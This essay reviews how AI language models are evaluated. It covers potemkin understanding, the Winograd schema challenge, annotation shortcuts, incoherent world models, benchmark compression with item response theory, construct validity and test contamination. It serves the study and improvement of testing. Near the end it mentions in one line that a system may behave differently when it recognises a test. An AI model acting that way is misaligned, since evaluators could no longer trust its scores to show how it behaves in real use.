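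The underlying theorem is that, for any large enough n, the verifier can't prove a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Suppose it could. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print the x in it. This program contains little more than the verifier's rules and the number n, so x would have a description much shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n. The argument is correct, and it closely follows one that Chaitin published in 1974.

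But the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. To certify a case x, a verifier has to prove only P(x), not that x is complex. Suppose the policy is that a car's speed stays below 50, and x contains the speed along with a million bits of random sensor data. The verifier can read the speed and compare it with 50, however complex the rest of x is. Policies like this satisfy all of Hasan's assumptions, yet a verifier that can do ordinary arithmetic certifies every compliant case.

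Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof to each output. This is sensible, but it would fail if he were right, because the uncertifiable cases would have no proof for the verifier to accept.

Verifiers have limits when no computation can decide whether a case complies with a policy. Suppose the policy is that a program must never stop running, and the program searches for a contradiction in the verifier's own rules. If those rules are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, the program will run for ever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the verifier can't prove that it will. The program is quite short, so its complexity doesn't explain why the verifier fails.

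## Passing an exam without the skill it stands for

A tester who knows all the ways a system could be wrong may need only a few items to rule them out. Teachers nearly know this about their pupils, because people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will repeat the mistake in every haiku, so the teacher needs to see only one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work on people because human misunderstandings are limited in this way, and that the same exams are valid for AI models only if models misunderstand things as people do.

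### Keystone sets

Let X be the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haiku. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a human might hold, so all its members except f* are human misunderstandings. A *keystone set* is a smallest teaching set for F_h, so f* is the only interpretation in F_h that labels all its texts correctly.

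Suppose people misunderstood haiku in only two ways, either by thinking the middle line has eight syllables or by accepting any three lines that total 17 syllables. Two poems would then make a keystone set. People with the first misunderstanding would wrongly accept a 5-8-5 poem, and people with the second would wrongly accept a 6-6-5 poem.

Models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. If F_l is the same as F_h, the two poems test a model as well as they test a person. But a model might judge both poems correctly and still reject every haiku that mentions a city, a mistake no teacher would think to check for. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A model has it when it judges every text in a keystone set correctly but misjudges some other text.

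They accept that a random sample of exam questions still predicts the score on further questions from the same exam. They object to inferring from that score that the system can do everything else a person with the same score could do.

### Defining a concept and using it

Nobody has a list of all human misunderstandings of a concept, so researchers have to use judgement to choose a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues chose definitions, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models got 94.2% of the definitions right.

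The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In classification, they said whether an example fitted the concept. The examples included poems from competitions held after the models' training, games written by economics PhD students, and 40 Reddit posts labelled by psychologists. In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as including a given word. In editing, they changed or completed an example so that it did or did not fit. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong for concepts it had defined correctly.

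GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it said the two words do not rhyme.

| Model | Classification, as published | Classification, share wrong | Generation, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
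| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The classification column appears twice because Mancoridis and colleagues double the failure rate on yes-no questions, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. Critics object that this makes the results look worse than they are. One can defend the doubling as a correction for luck. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets (1 − k)/2 of them wrong, and doubling this gives 1 − k, the share it guessed. But a model with a consistent misconception isn't guessing, and a user wants to know how often the answer is wrong, which is 27.5%. The generation and editing rates are not doubled, so a reader who halves all three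 columns goes too far. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints an overall classification rate of 0.44, although its rows for the seven models are unchanged and average 0.55.)

A more serious weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues report no results from people on the same tasks. They looked through the failures and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. But students often memorise a definition they can't apply, which is why teachers also set exercises. So even for people, giving a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding.

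Mancoridis and colleagues simulated larger keystone sets that required up to four correct classifications as well as a correct definition. They counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, which they describe as a modest gain. However, ten out of ten is a strict standard, since a model that classifies 91% of examples correctly would meet it only about 40% of the time.

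The gap between defining a concept and using it also depends heavily on the task. Gemini-2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, where a program checked its payoff tables, while Claude-3.5 failed none of the generation tasks on psychological biases. Some failures may have come from extra conditions in the prompts rather than the concept. For example, a prompt for a literary technique could require a text without adjectives or one in which every sentence starts with a verb. Each model also produced only one example per concept, so the 95% interval for Claude-3.5's generation rate runs from about 7% to 39%.

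### Models that disagree with themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues also used an automated procedure that doesn't depend on the choice of concepts. It starts with a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The same model then grades the answers in a separate request. Its grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling).

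They call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model that wrongly approves its own mistakes goes undetected. But the procedure counts errors at more than one stage. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. A model that answers 10% of questions wrongly and independently misgrades 10% of answers would mark 18% of its own answers wrong, so the result is not a lower bound on how often it gets a single question wrong.

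In a simpler check, nine models wrote examples and counterexamples of the 32 concepts and later had to classify them as one or the other. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier answers 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the automated procedure (33% compared with 23%).

The models in these tables date from 2024 and early 2025. Such failures still occurred in Claude Sonnet 4, a slightly later model, but we can't tell from one example how often they occur, and models released since then would have to be tested separately.

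### The Winograd schema challenge

The keystone argument is a reason to write tests specifically for machines, with items that defeat the tricks a machine might use. Levesque tried this with the Winograd schema challenge, which he proposed in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge's history. Davis wrote most of the items.

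The best-known item reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," and asks what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People find this so easy that they hardly notice the ambiguity, but the obvious way to resolve it uses knowledge about fitting objects into containers.

A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences like this, identical except for one or two words that change what the pronoun refers to. Levesque added rules against easy clues. He excluded a sentence in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. He also excluded one in which a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

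The two sentences in each pair differ only in words that change the correct answer, and the tester picks one of the two at random. Any simple rule that ignores those words, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time on average. The tester doesn't have to list these rules in advance to rule them out. Testing a primality rule on equal numbers of primes and composites uses the same method.

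Winograd schemas are hard to write. Levesque's paper contained 18, and Davis added 89 at about three an hour. The standard collection grew to 285 sentences, and researchers usually use the first 273. In the only formal competition, in 2016, six programs tackled 60 similar pronoun problems taken mostly from books, and the best got 58% right. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection to 2018, with a score of 57.1%.

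Scores then rose quickly. In May 2019, Kocijan's team reached 72.5% by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on pronoun problems. By November, another team had reached 90.1% with a similar approach. If the 273 sentences were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for that score would be about 86–93%, so the small number of items doesn't explain the result.

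The simplest word associations don't explain scores of 90% either. Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke Levesque's rule against such associations. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, which is roughly where the field stood in 2018 but far below 90%. Kocijan and colleagues cite further explanations from a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues: lenient scoring, remaining clues in the data, and knowledge that leaked in from the huge training texts. Scores dropped significantly when Elazar's team corrected for these. But the study covered only models with extra training on the task, so it doesn't explain why later models did well without that training.

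Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the items were easy for people and easy to score, but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to as well. The collection also covered little of common sense; for example, only one schema involved reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract clever techniques for solving this one kind of problem.

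Some critics had wanted programs to explain their choices. In later tests, models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation. But explanations are much harder to score than noun choices, and Kocijan and colleagues suspect that if they had been required, people would only have argued about the scoring instead.

They also point to nonsensical answers from language models of their time as evidence that machines still lacked common sense. That evidence is now out of date. But even if later models do have common sense, passing the challenge can't establish that, because the models of 2019 passed without it.

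### Answering without the question

A *shortcut* is a simple strategy that scores well because of a regularity that the test has and the real task lacks. Researchers can look for one by removing the part of each item that a test-taker should need to answer it. If the score stays well above chance, the remaining part contains clues to the answer.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examines tests in which a model reads two sentences and says whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives about 33%. A simple word-based classifier that saw only the second sentence, and so could not compare the two, got about 67% on SNLI, the most popular of these tests, and 53% on MultiNLI, a more varied one.

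The cause was how people wrote the items. Paid workers received the first sentence and invented a second one for each answer. When they needed a contradiction, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never", so those words predicted the answer. A new random sample of items from the same workers would have had the same flaw.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen then built HANS, a test designed to catch one suspected family of shortcuts, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In one type of pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", so answering "yes" whenever all the words match gives the wrong answer.

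This rule works well on ordinary items. In the MultiNLI training data, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI after training on it. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the answer was "yes" and did far worse than guessing when the answer was "no". Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data largely fixed the problem. Larger models have since done much better on such sentences, so HANS is now mainly valuable for its method, which was to choose items that would expose a suspected flaw, much as 341 exposes the flaw in the Fermat rule.

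In multiple-choice tests, researchers can hide the question and show only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger reported in 2024 that language models tested this way did better than always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 33 percentage points.

Such a score doesn't always mean that the test is faulty. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question, which takes real knowledge.

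Their tool is meant to separate the two. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are each given only the options, and they choose an answer and guess the question. A model then judges whether the guessed question matches the real one. If the models choose correctly but guess a different question, the tool flags the item as having a shortcut. GPT-5's judgements matched those of human annotators on 82% of a sample, compared with 64% for a judge that never flagged anything.

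In an audit of 12 benchmarks, the tool flagged 21% of the items in one of them. *BenchMarker* calls this benchmark ScholarIQA, apparently a slip for Social Intelligence QA, a test of social common sense with three options per item. If three models guessed independently at random, at least two would be right on about 26% of such items, and the tool could flag those items even if they contained no clue. The 21% figure is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts, although real models don't guess at random.

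Changes meant to fix a test can also introduce flaws. Balepur and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, lowered scores by adding answer options written by a language model. These were meant to be wrong, but some were implausible and some were correct.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

A model can also score almost perfectly on a fair test and still lack the knowledge the score seems to show. Vafa, Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, a model had to produce a route one turn at a time.

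Nearly all the turns were legal. The current intersection could also be identified from the models' internal numbers more than 90% of the time, so even a tester who looked inside the models might have concluded that they had learned the street map.

Legal moves are weak evidence of such knowledge. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold six, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random can't make an illegal move until a column is full. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter requirement from the theory of finite-state machines. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should treat the same continuations as legal after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should usually treat some continuation as legal after one but not the other. Models trained on the shortest routes often failed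 both checks.

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's routes. It contained streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to routes from the real map of Manhattan and reconstructed a map in the same way. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not explain why the model's map was incoherent.

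The flaw caused errors when a journey departed from the model's planned route. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in 100, the share of valid routes from a model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A model trained on random wandering handled detours far better, although its reconstructed map was also incoherent. Its training data included many more of the situations that a detour produces.

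Some of the same researchers tried a different approach in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model to predict planets' orbits, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces between the bodies, to see whether it would use Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best described its force predictions was nonsense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

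In the board game Othello, the same approach suggested that models often track which moves are legal next rather than the full position. This makes sense for a model whose only task is to predict the next move. Other researchers have found good evidence that Othello models do represent the board, so it would be too strong to say that they learn no structure. They seem to learn as much of it as their training rewards, which may be less than a tester assumes.

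### Slips and unfair items

A system can fail an altered test and still have the competence being tested. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker says, which tiredness, distraction and limited memory can affect. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, argued that researchers should make the same allowance for machines. A person who misreads small print can still read, and a model may likewise fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested.

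In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed to zero once puzzles passed a certain size. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, cited the results to claim that language models were hitting fundamental barriers. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, whose author had reproduced some of the experiments, disputed his claim.

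One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs between three pegs. It takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models ran out of space for their answers or deliberately stopped writing, and that they did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. He also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three had no solution, but the scoring still counted them as failures by the models.

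A tester can easily check for both problems by confirming that an item has a solution, giving it to people, and allowing the model to use a different format or more time. The pattern of errors also helps, because slips should be scattered across the items. BERT's errors on HANS fell almost entirely on pairs where the right answer was "no", which is hard to explain as carelessness.

The potemkin results are less clear. GPT-4o correctly identified that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out", which suggests that it had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it while writing the poem, so the error could be called a slip. O3-mini's low rate of self-contradiction also fits the idea that some of these failures disappear when a model can check its work before answering, but its poor result on the automated procedure doesn't fit.

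The objection can defend a claim that a model is competent, but not a claim that it is reliable. Someone who asks for a rhyming poem and gets one that doesn't rhyme has a bad poem, even if the model is able to rhyme. A failure rate should therefore include slips, unless the system in use can catch them.

### From the exam to the patient

People who use a model can also introduce failures that never occur when the model is tested alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Participants read medical scenarios prepared by doctors and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking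 after themselves to calling an ambulance.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, many people left out symptoms that the models needed. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but along with others, and participants didn't always recognise which one mattered. Small differences in wording could also change the advice a great deal. Two people who described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain got opposite recommendations, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

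Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models did much better on medical exam questions than people did with the models' help. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it also got better results than the real participants.

The participants were acting out a description, and people with real symptoms might give fuller answers or might panic. All three models are from 2024, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would narrow the gap without any change in its exam score. Finding out requires another trial with people, because the system in use is the model and the person together. Each item in such a trial takes a participant's time, so testers have a strong reason to use as few items as they can.

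## Predicting a long benchmark from a few items

Benchmarks that need no human participants can still require a lot of computation. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) mention in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* that running one 176-billion-parameter model through HELM, a large collection of language tests, took 4,200 hours on graphics processors. Researchers have therefore looked for small sets of items that predict a model's score on a whole benchmark. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated models' accuracy on the 14,000 questions of MMLU from 100 of them, with an average error of under two percentage points. For a model that gets 70% right, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average.

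Chosen items can predict a benchmark score better than random ones because models' answers are correlated. Suppose 200 earlier models have answered every question, and the models that got one algebra question right are nearly always the ones that got forty others right. A new model's answer to that question is a good guide to how it will do on the other forty. One method groups the questions by which earlier models got them right, asks the new model one question from each group, and weights each answer by the size of the group. This method works badly with few earlier models. Ten models can produce only 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers, so many of MMLU's questions would share a pattern by chance.

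### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes these correlations with a few numbers. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The *discrimination*, a, sets how quickly that chance changes with ability. If a is 1.5, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 82% chance, and a model one unit below has an 18% chance. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so testers often set the average ability of their reference models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

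Testers first fit all these numbers to the answers of earlier models. They then keep each item's a and b fixed, ask the new model some of the items, and find the θ that makes its answers most probable. That θ gives the model's chance of success on each item they didn't ask, and so a prediction of its full score.

The *information* in an item, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the answer helps in estimating ability. It is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. If a model's answers are independent given its ability, the information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about one over the square root of the total. When a = 1.5 and b = θ, P is 0.5 and each item contributes 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625. A hundred such items contribute 56.25, so the standard error is 1/7.5, or about 0.13.

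The difficulties of the full benchmark's items determine how much an error of 0.13 in estimated ability changes the predicted score. Suppose they follow a bell curve centred on the model's ability, with a standard deviation of 2. Many items are then so easy or so hard that a small change in ability barely affects the model's chance of answering them correctly, and the error shifts the predicted score by only about 2.3 percentage points. A score estimated from 100 random items would have a standard error of 5 points, and matching the precision of the 100 chosen items would take about 470 random ones.

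This example assumes the tester already has a hundred items that suit the model. If the items are too easy, the estimate gets much worse.

| How far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Standard error from 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.006 | 1.34 |

In the last row, the model has a 78% chance of getting all hundred items right, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on its ability. Long benchmarks have the same problem. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but were more than 20 points apart on a harder version.

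Kipnis and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole range of abilities with one short test. Their *metabench* draws on the results of more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks with 28,632 items. They divided the range of abilities into bands and chose the most informative item for each. The root-mean-square error of the predicted scores was 1.24 points for a single benchmark and 0.58 for the total.

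Predicting a benchmark score from a few items doesn't require item response theory. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions whose answers are strongly related to the total score but only weakly to one another, then fit a formula that predicts the total from those answers. When fitted to 30 earlier models and given 5% of the questions, this method made smaller errors than the older methods on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. But its predictions were somewhat too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, so Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao advise against using the chosen questions on models much better or worse than the earlier ones. Their main use for the method is tracking a model during training, when each new checkpoint resembles the last.

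### Choosing the next item

An *adaptive test* selects items separately for each model. It usually starts with an item of medium difficulty. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of θ and picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate, so a model that keeps succeeding gets harder items. The test ends when the standard error is small enough. An item's information depends on its discrimination, a, as well as its difficulty. An item with a = 2 and a difficulty one unit from the estimate provides information of 0.42, while an item with a = 1 and a difficulty equal to the estimate provides 0.25.

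According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 method called Fluid Benchmarking fitted the two-parameter model to 102 language models and then needed only a fiftieth as many MMLU items. Another method, ATLAS, chooses items on the same principle. Both need a large bank of items whose difficulty is already known, and neither can measure a model for which every item is easy.

Wang and colleagues propose adding new items when a new model is outside the range of the item bank. They build the bank by having nine reference models attempt each item 40 times, and keep an item only if at least one of the nine passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. To extend the bank, a search program combines simple requests with complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection, and looks for combinations that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then attempt the new items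 too, which places those items on the existing scale.

The last step gets harder the further ahead the new model is. Wang and colleagues use a version of the formula in which a is always 1. If an item's difficulty is four units above the ability of the best reference model, that model has a 1.8% chance of passing on each attempt and a 48% chance of failing all 40. If it fails them all, the tester knows that the item is very hard for the reference models, but not how hard.

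### When the new model is the strongest yet

Evaluators often want to predict the score of a model that is better than all its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they fitted the methods to a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they fitted the methods to the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

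| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Regression on a random sample was among the best methods for predicting the scores of similar models, but among the worst for stronger ones. Using four times as many items hardly reduced the error for stronger models, because most of it no longer came from chance. The regression formula described how weak models' answers relate to their total scores, and strong models don't follow the same relation. The plain average was about equally accurate in both experiments because it doesn't use other models' results.

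The method in the last row is the safest way to use past results. It starts with the new model's average score on a random sample of items, then corrects it using predictions, based on earlier models' answers, of how the new model would do on every item. Suppose the model scores 80% on the sample, and the predictions average 80% for the sampled items but 76% for the others. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest of the benchmark, so the estimate drops to about 76%. If the predictions are useless, the correction does little harm on average, but it doesn't reduce the number of items that need to be tested.

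Zhang and colleagues write that no method beats plain random sampling with twice as many items. Their averages support this for stronger models, but for similar models, regression on 50 items had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average of 100 items. Their second experiment is harsher than most real releases, because a developer usually has results from models only slightly weaker than the new one. Still, doubling a random sample is often worth the small amount of extra testing, because the estimate doesn't depend on what earlier models were like. The published errors of a compressed benchmark are averages over models like those already tested, so they are a good guide only if the new model fails in similar ways.

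### A word game that tracks science scores

A short test can predict a benchmark without using any of its questions. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), Nordfors had twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write analogies and grade one another's. A model writes a short passage with blanks, then fills them with several sets of words, each of which makes the passage true of a different, unrelated subject. In one example, a "navigator" senses a "gradient" in a "space". The navigator can be a bacterium in a chemical environment or a climber on a mountain.

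Each model wrote five such passages with five sets of words for each. Its total score combined the accuracy and quality of its writing with its accuracy and consistency as a judge. There was no answer key, so Nordfors measured a judge's accuracy by how closely its ratings of factual correctness matched the other models' ratings, giving more weight to judges that agreed with the rest. The total scores correlated at 0.98 with the models' scores on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

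This is strong evidence that the game and GPQA rank these twelve models in nearly the same order, but weaker evidence about other models. The usual 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.93 to 0.99. Among the top eight models the correlation was 0.94, with an interval of about 0.70 to 0.99. Both intervals assume that the models were a random sample, which they were not. Six came from OpenAI, including two versions of GPT-4o, and three were versions of Claude Opus, so they amount to fewer than twelve independent cases. They also ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 4.5, and many skills improve over such a range.

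Even with a correlation of 0.98, predictions from the game would typically miss by about 3 points if the models' GPQA scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. That is more than the gap between many competing models. Parts of the game are also unstable. One judge's rating for factual competence was 4.68 in the first run, 3.81 in the second and 0.01 in the third, although the total had a correlation of at least 0.92 with GPQA in every run. Nordfors checked that no GPQA answers had leaked into the prompts, but could not rule out that some models had seen more of the GPQA questions in training than others.

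Another experiment suggests that the correlation may not hold when a single model changes. According to Anthropic's figures, letting Claude Opus 4 reason before answering raised its GPQA score from 74.9% to 79.6%. When Nordfors switched reasoning on for four other models, their ratings for factual accuracy in the game changed by less than a point on a ten-point scale, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. The intervals were wide, so a modest effect is possible. But if reasoning doesn't affect the game ratings, a developer who used the game in place of GPQA would miss an improvement in answering science questions.

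### One ability behind many benchmarks

The game and GPQA may agree because both reflect something broader. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists describe with a *general factor*. Language models show a similar pattern. Kipnis and colleagues found a single common factor behind their six benchmarks, and its rank correlation with the total score was 0.94.

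Some researchers use such patterns to predict scores without any new items. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts results on 133 benchmarks from results on others. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) considers a model that has answered none of a benchmark's questions, and uses its answers to other tasks and other models' answers to that benchmark. Such predictions can be accurate and can help evaluators decide which tests to run, but they are made before anyone has seen the model attempt the task.

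Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the common factor is often largely a stand-in for the model's size. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so a factor that tracks size will predict many scores without measuring any particular skill. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading scores among children aged five to eleven because both increase with age, but it doesn't show whether a particular child can read.

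A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns combines two earlier approaches. Psychologists' factor models explain scores by hidden abilities plus measurement error, but leave out model size. Computer scientists' scaling laws include size but not measurement error. In Kearns's *structured capabilities model*, size affects the abilities, which determine the scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the structured model removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks better than the scaling-law approach.

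This explains better why scores differ, but it still estimates each model's ability relative to other models. An ability of 2 means that a model is two standard deviations above the average reference model. If the reference models are all bad at a task, a model with an ability of 2 may be bad at it too.

Some benchmarks disagree even on how models rank. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report contradictory rankings from benchmarks meant to test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. This compares the models' potential, which is useful to someone who plans to train them further but is less informative about how they perform as released. A benchmark's name can also mislead, because its items often require a mix of skills. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark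 Profiling*, argue that scores often overstate ability because they hide this mix.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A short test that perfectly predicts a benchmark score still has the benchmark's gaps. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for such gaps with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features. Another program gives each feature a short description, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". If a benchmark's questions hardly ever activate a feature, the benchmark probably tests little of the subject described.

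They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten benchmarks. About 1% of the features (314) were missing from all ten. One of these concerned explaining why the assistant needs more information, which matters if patients leave out symptoms. Every benchmark but one lacked at least 30% of the features. Some of these gaps are expected, since a maths test has no reason to cover football. Gaps within a benchmark's own subject are more useful to know about. For example, SWE-bench hardly covers compilers or computer security, and none of its 12 software projects is mainly about either.

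The method can also miss gaps, because it can't detect a subject that the model doesn't represent internally. The automatic descriptions may be inaccurate, and a low score on a feature may mean only that the feature appears in hard questions. Bohacek and colleagues present the method as a way to find and fix gaps, but finding none wouldn't show that a benchmark is complete.

Compressing a benchmark can create further gaps. Suppose we test fifty adding machines on a benchmark of 10,000 lists, a tenth of which contain repeated numbers but need no carrying. The machines differ only in how often they drop a carry, so they all get that tenth right. Those lists don't help rank the machines, so a program that selects informative items will discard them, as would Wang and colleagues' filter.

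A new machine might never drop a carry but count repeated numbers only once. If the short test contains no lists with repeats, the machine gets a perfect score, and its predicted score on the full benchmark is close to 100%, although its real score is at most 90%. A random sample of 100 lists from the full benchmark would have had only about one chance in 38,000 of missing the fault.

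## Tests the system has seen, was tuned to or can recognise

For a random sample of 100 lists to expose the machine that miscounts repeats, the lists must be new to the machine. Random sampling works when a system treats an item in the test exactly as it would treat the same item elsewhere. It fails if the system learned the answers in training or behaves differently when it recognises a test. The score also misleads if developers used the same items to choose between versions of the system.

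### Items the system has already seen

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems of the kind in a benchmark, but its training data included 30% of the benchmark's items with their answers, and it has memorised them. It gets all of those right, along with 60% of the remaining 70%, so it scores 30 + 42 = 72%, which is 12 points above its score on new problems.

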